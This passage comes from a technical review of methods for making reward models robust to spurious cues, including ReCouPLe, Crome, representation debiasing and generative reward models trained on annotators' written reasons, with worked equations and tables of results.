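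Shi and colleagues blame the way the loss averages over tokens. If the label has 2 tokens and the reason 98, the label makes up 2% of the average and the model hardly learns it. Their best method, Align, averages over label tokens and reason tokens separately and then adds the two averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Align}} = \bar{\ell}_{\text{label}} + \bar{\ell}_{\text{reason}}$$

The label then counts as much as the reason, however long the reason is. The same problem may have contributed to the losses that Ross and colleagues found with large training sets, where a model could learn a lot from the labels alone.

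It may also explain why writing the reason first worked so well with planted cues and so badly here. When a cue matches every label, a model that learns the labels well also learns the cue, so it helps if the reason takes up most of the loss and the model learns less from the labels. Learning less from them only hurts performance when the labels are clean and the test data come from the same source as the training data. Shi and colleagues also report that adding reasons to training on many tasks improved performance on unseen tasks to the level of models ten times as large, though they ran each of those experiments only once.

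### What the input has to contain

Highlights are enough when the evidence is in particular words, those words mean the same thing elsewhere, and the spurious cue lies outside them. Film and product reviews nearly meet these conditions. A developer with such data could start with a few hundred highlights and compare them with randomly chosen words before paying anyone to rewrite reviews.

Highlights are not enough if the spurious cue is present in the evidence itself. In the pneumonia data, most regions of an X-ray were sufficient to identify the hospital, so a radiologist who highlighted the lungs would also have highlighted traces of the hospital. A caregiver's writing style also affects the words that describe the patient's condition. A counterfactual version of the note, rewritten in another caregiver's style, changes those words too, which highlighting them can't do.

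If the confounder isn't in the input, training on the reasons can't make up for its absence. In the heart-disease example, an annotator can highlight only the patient's weight. A model that writes its reason first could learn to write "probably a smoker", but it would have to guess this from the weight, based on the smoking rate in the training data. Its estimate of a thin patient's risk would be the same as with standard training, and just as wrong in the clinic. If nobody knows the clinic's smoking rate, the developer can only prepare for a range of possible rates, as UV-DRO does.

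## Reasons attached to preference judgements

Annotators often compare two outputs instead of labelling one. A reward model learns from such choices to give each output or behaviour a score, and the developer then trains another system, such as a chatbot or a robot's controller, to score highly. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends on the difference between the scores $r$:

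$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A spurious cue can do more damage in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever raises the reward model's score. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the chatbot learns to write long answers.

### What a bare choice leaves open

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the arm picks up a large red box in one option and a small blue box in the other, and the annotator always prefers the large red one.

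Suppose the reward model gives $w_s$ points for a large box and $w_c$ points for a red one. In training, the scores always differ by $w_s + w_c$, so the choices constrain only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 3 and 1 fit as well as weights of 1 and 3, and both predict the annotator's choice with 98% probability. Given a large blue box and a small red one, the first model predicts that the annotator will choose the large box with 88% probability, and the second with 12%.

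"Because the box is large" would settle it. This reason works like a highlight, since it points to a feature that is visible in the input. (In *Tell me why* (2024), people give actual highlights, by marking the moments in a robot's behaviour that decided their preference.)

### Correlated qualities and hidden aims

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses the problem in causal terms. To predict preferences in new situations, a developer needs data in which the features that matter occur in every combination. Perfectly correlated features make this impossible, and strongly correlated ones make it hard with limited data.

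They tested this on UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two scores in training. The test pairs came either from the training distribution or from one where the correlation was negative.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
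|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same distribution (%) | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Accuracy, negative correlation (%) | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

The gap of almost 5 points at zero correlation can't come from a correlation in training, so the shifted pairs were probably harder to rank anyway. But the gap doubles as the correlation rises. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset, so the problem is realistic.

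Their second concern is confounding, because users who write their own prompts have aims that influence both what they ask and which answer they prefer. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset, one group asked for help and chose the more helpful answer, while another tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the less harmful one. The data therefore don't show what the first group would prefer in response to a dangerous request.

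Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset in which every prompt had synthetic labels for both aims. They trained three kinds of reward model, each given the user's aim. When aim and type of prompt always matched in training, all three were less than 55% accurate on mismatched cases. Including mismatched cases in training improved accuracy. A network designed to ignore the type of prompt also helped, but not enough when aim and type always matched in training.

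In practice, the user's aim usually goes unrecorded, so it is an unmeasured variable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest uncovering it by asking users for the reasons behind their preferences, but they didn't test the idea. An answer such as "I was checking whether it would refuse" would be an additional reason in the full sense.

### ReCouPLe: a reason as a direction

Hwang and colleagues use reasons of the simpler kind, which name a visible feature. Their method, ReCouPLe, has five steps:

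1. A frozen language model, T5, turns the task description and the stated reason into vectors $\theta$ and $\psi$. A trainable network turns each behaviour $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, and the behaviour's score is $\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta$.
2. The method splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part along the reason and a remainder:
$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$
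3. It trains the network to predict the annotator's choice from the score of the first part alone, $\phi_\parallel \cdot \theta$.
4. It penalises the network if the remainder also separates the two behaviours. The strict version requires $\phi_\perp \cdot \theta$ to be equal for both. The loose version only requires the difference along the reason to be larger.
5. It limits how much of the total score the first part can account for, so that the remainder keeps other information about the task.

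For example, let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (1, 1)$, and suppose the network gives the large red box the vector (1, 3) and the small blue one (0, 0). The total scores are 4 and 0, which give the choice a probability of 98%. But only 1 of the 4 points lies along the reason, and that point alone gives a probability of 73%. The strict penalty on the remainder is $3^2 = 9$. Training therefore moves the difference between the boxes into the first coordinate. The finished model scores new behaviours without a reason.

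However, these equations do not tie the direction $\psi$ to size. If the large box is always red, the network can satisfy every term by representing redness along the "larger" direction. Adding a second task in which the large box is blue and the reason is the same helps, because size is then the simplest feature that explains both. Hwang and colleagues also attribute the result partly to tasks with different pairings of colour and size.

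### What the 1.5 and the 2 refer to

The main experiments used a simulated robot that had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two, and the test swapped the colours. The baselines were reward models trained without reasons on one task or several, and RFP, which uses the reason as an additional training target without separating out the remainder. The last two columns are averages over all four tasks.

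| Accuracy with colours swapped (%) | Pick, two training tasks | Place, two training tasks | Four tasks | Four tasks, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons, separate tasks | 54.0 | 83.0 | 80.6 | 32.3 |
| No reasons, tasks together | 60.0 | 82.0 | 86.4 | 70.5 |
| RFP | 62.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0 | 94.0 | 87.8 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.9 | 98.5 |

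The abstract's claim of up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy matches the first column, where 82.0% is 1.52 times 54.0%. That ratio compares a model trained on two tasks with reasons to one trained on a single task without them. The fairer baseline, trained on the same two tasks, scored 60.0%, which makes the ratio 1.37. With four tasks, the advantage over that baseline shrinks to 1.4 points, presumably because more tasks with opposite colours already weaken the correlation.

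The gains are much larger when the model is given camera images rather than a list of sizes, colours and positions. Accuracy far below 50%, as in the first row, means that the model is relying on colour.

The second claim, twice the downstream policy performance in novel tasks, refers to how often a robot succeeds after training on the learned rewards. The only novel task was Pick-Place in Meta-World, another robot simulator, and the baselines were RFP and the joint model without reasons. Hwang and colleagues show the success rates only in a chart, so readers can't tell from the text whether success doubled from a low rate or a high one. Reward accuracy on this task rose from 54.7% without reasons to 66.3% with strict ReCouPLe.

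The experiments used synthetic reasons rather than reasons written by people. In the cube tasks, every comparison had the same reason, "the cube is larger", and the task description already mentioned the larger cube. In Meta-World, a program with access to the true reward and its components, such as grip or distance to the goal, chose a reason at random, favouring components on which the preferred behaviour had the largest advantage. These reasons always refer to the true reward, but human reasons may not.

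The identical reasons also make the cube experiments hard to interpret. A reason that never varies can't distinguish one comparison from another, so it only gives the tasks a common direction. An irrelevant sentence attached to every comparison might have done this just as well, but Hwang and colleagues don't report such a control. The reasons helped only in combination with the penalty on the remainder. Without the penalty, ReCouPLe scored 72.6% with two tasks, barely above the 71.0% average of the joint model without reasons, and it did worse than that model with four tasks.

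A better test used two Meta-World tasks, each with four or five different reasons. Floor colour matched the preference in training, and this match was reversed in the test. The joint model without reasons got 36.7% and 22.7% right on the two tasks, while loose ReCouPLe got 79.3% and 90.0%.

The method doesn't seem to need many reasons. Accuracy on Pick was 78.3% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons and 82.0% with reasons for all of them. Using 16 different phrasings of the reasons raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both results are encouraging for anyone paying people to write reasons, since those reasons would vary in wording and might be missing for most comparisons.

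### Crome: attributes from a language model

Pragya Srivastava, Harman Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the training data instead. Their method, Crome, works in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute. Each rewrite forms a training pair with its original, and the better version is the preferred one.
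3. The program attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as a tie.
4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and trains on these together with the original data.

The second step resembles a label-flipping edit, because it changes what justifies the preference. The third is meant to remove everything else. If neither answer addresses the question, the longer one shouldn't win for being longer. For a score difference $\Delta$, the loss on a tied pair is

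$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Nobody has to name length or formatting as a spurious cue.

Crome's attributes come from a language model, not from annotators, and even the original preferences, from UltraFeedback, are AI feedback. Crome therefore provides no evidence about human reasons, but a method that uses human reasons would have to outperform it.

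With Gemma-2-9B as the reward model, Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method, and 81.2% for ordinary training. The largest gain over RRM was on safety, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. This is a little surprising, because an abusive answer is worse than a polite one whatever the question, and the tied pairs could have taught the model otherwise. On reWordBench, which rewrites test cases without changing their meaning, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change.

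When Pragya Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, the gain over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining gain as a sign that the strength comes from the causal method. But the size of the drop suggests that a good part of the original gain depends on what the language model knows.

The list of attributes could also be wrong. If the language model lists a confident tone as a mark of quality, Crome will train the reward model to give confident answers higher scores. Researchers could use annotators' reasons to check such a list, much as people could strike insults from UNMASK's list of spurious patterns.

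### Inferring the valid features without reasons

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to recover the valid features without asking anyone to name them. They assume that hidden variables, some of them spurious, generate each text, and they prove two results about when the non-spurious variables can be identified.

The first result requires a label for the spurious attribute, such as answer length. If this attribute affects the spurious variables strongly enough, a model can recover the variables that are independent of it. However, valid features may not be independent of it. Complete answers tend to be longer, so a method that keeps only what is unrelated to length may discard completeness.

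The second result requires no such label, but it needs several annotators who rely on different features. If one relies on features 1 to 4 and another on features 3 to 5, the method keeps features 3 and 4, which they share. This works only if every annotator uses all the valid features and no spurious feature influences all of them. If everyone is drawn to long answers, the method treats length as valid. Reasons could help here, because people influenced by length may still give accuracy as their reason.

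The experiments on text cover only the first result. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right" accompanied correct answers in the training data, but did so less often in the test data. In the other, product reviews that mentioned colour were positive and those that mentioned size were negative, and this pattern was weaker or reversed in the test data. Worst-case accuracy rose from 47% to 63% in the first experiment and from 31% to 60% in the second. The method clearly reduces reliance on the cue, but 60% is still poor for telling positive reviews from negative ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also aims to make reward models less dependent on length and style.

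### What people's own reasons add

Two studies from 2026 use reasons written by people, taken from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences. Both train generative reward models, which are language models that write their reasons before choosing an answer. This is a form of self-rationalisation.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for adverts for "Tips" with a limit of 100. The annotator preferred the second answer, partly because the first left out the product name and exceeded 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second answer, but its reasons were the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters". Those reasons matched none of the annotator's four points, while the larger o3's reasons matched three.

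The researchers had GPT-5 split each annotator's explanation into separate points. During training, another language model checks which of the reward model's reasons match them. The reward is

$$R = \text{AP} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. AP, or average precision, is higher if the model finds more of the annotator's points and lists them early. If the annotator made four points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, AP is $(1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. A model that guesses the right answer for irrelevant reasons gets nothing.

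The comparison is well controlled, because the two versions of each model differ only in the reward.

| Accuracy (%) | Verdict only | Verdict and human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |

RM-Bench tests, among other things, whether style misleads a model, while JudgeBench tests knowledge and reasoning. Gains were larger on JudgeBench, so the reasons may have helped more by teaching the models to check answers carefully than by breaking a particular spurious correlation. The share of the annotators' points that a model found fell from 25% to 21% with the verdict-only reward, but rose to 37% with the combined reward.

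In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reward model a bonus when it chooses correctly and its main criticisms resemble the annotator's. A second model learns to predict this bonus for comparisons that have no human explanation. Removing the bonus lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven test sets, from an average of 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first average, which doesn't match its own results for the seven sets.) The difference was larger between chatbots trained with the two reward models. The chatbot whose reward model had received the bonus won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four AI judges.

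These studies isolate the effect of rewarding agreement with annotators' reasons, but they don't isolate what the human annotators contributed. Average precision gives partial credit, which is a more informative signal than right or wrong, and reasons written by a language model might provide such a signal too. Neither main comparison includes machine-written reasons or human reasons shuffled between examples, and neither adds a known spurious cue and then reverses it.

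Some indirect evidence suggests that people's reasons are hard to replace. Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared two ways of judging whether a reward model's criticism was sound. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged the criticism directly and 86% when it compared the criticism's main points with the annotator's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73% and 92%. But the test had only 49 examples, and the people who decided which criticisms were sound may themselves have relied on the annotators' explanations.

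Binghai Wang and colleagues also found that the best of 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recovered only about 40% of the annotators' points. They conclude that human annotation is still necessary. But people who agree on a label often give different reasons, so another annotator wouldn't have recovered every point either.

HelpSteer3 would make the missing comparison fairly easy, because its annotators have already written their reasons. A developer could train the same reward model three times: once with the original reasons, once with reasons written by a language model that is told which answer was preferred, and once with human reasons taken from other answer pairs. Testing all three on pairs where length or style favours the wrong answer would show whether the human reasons protect against spurious cues, and whether a language model's reasons do so as well.
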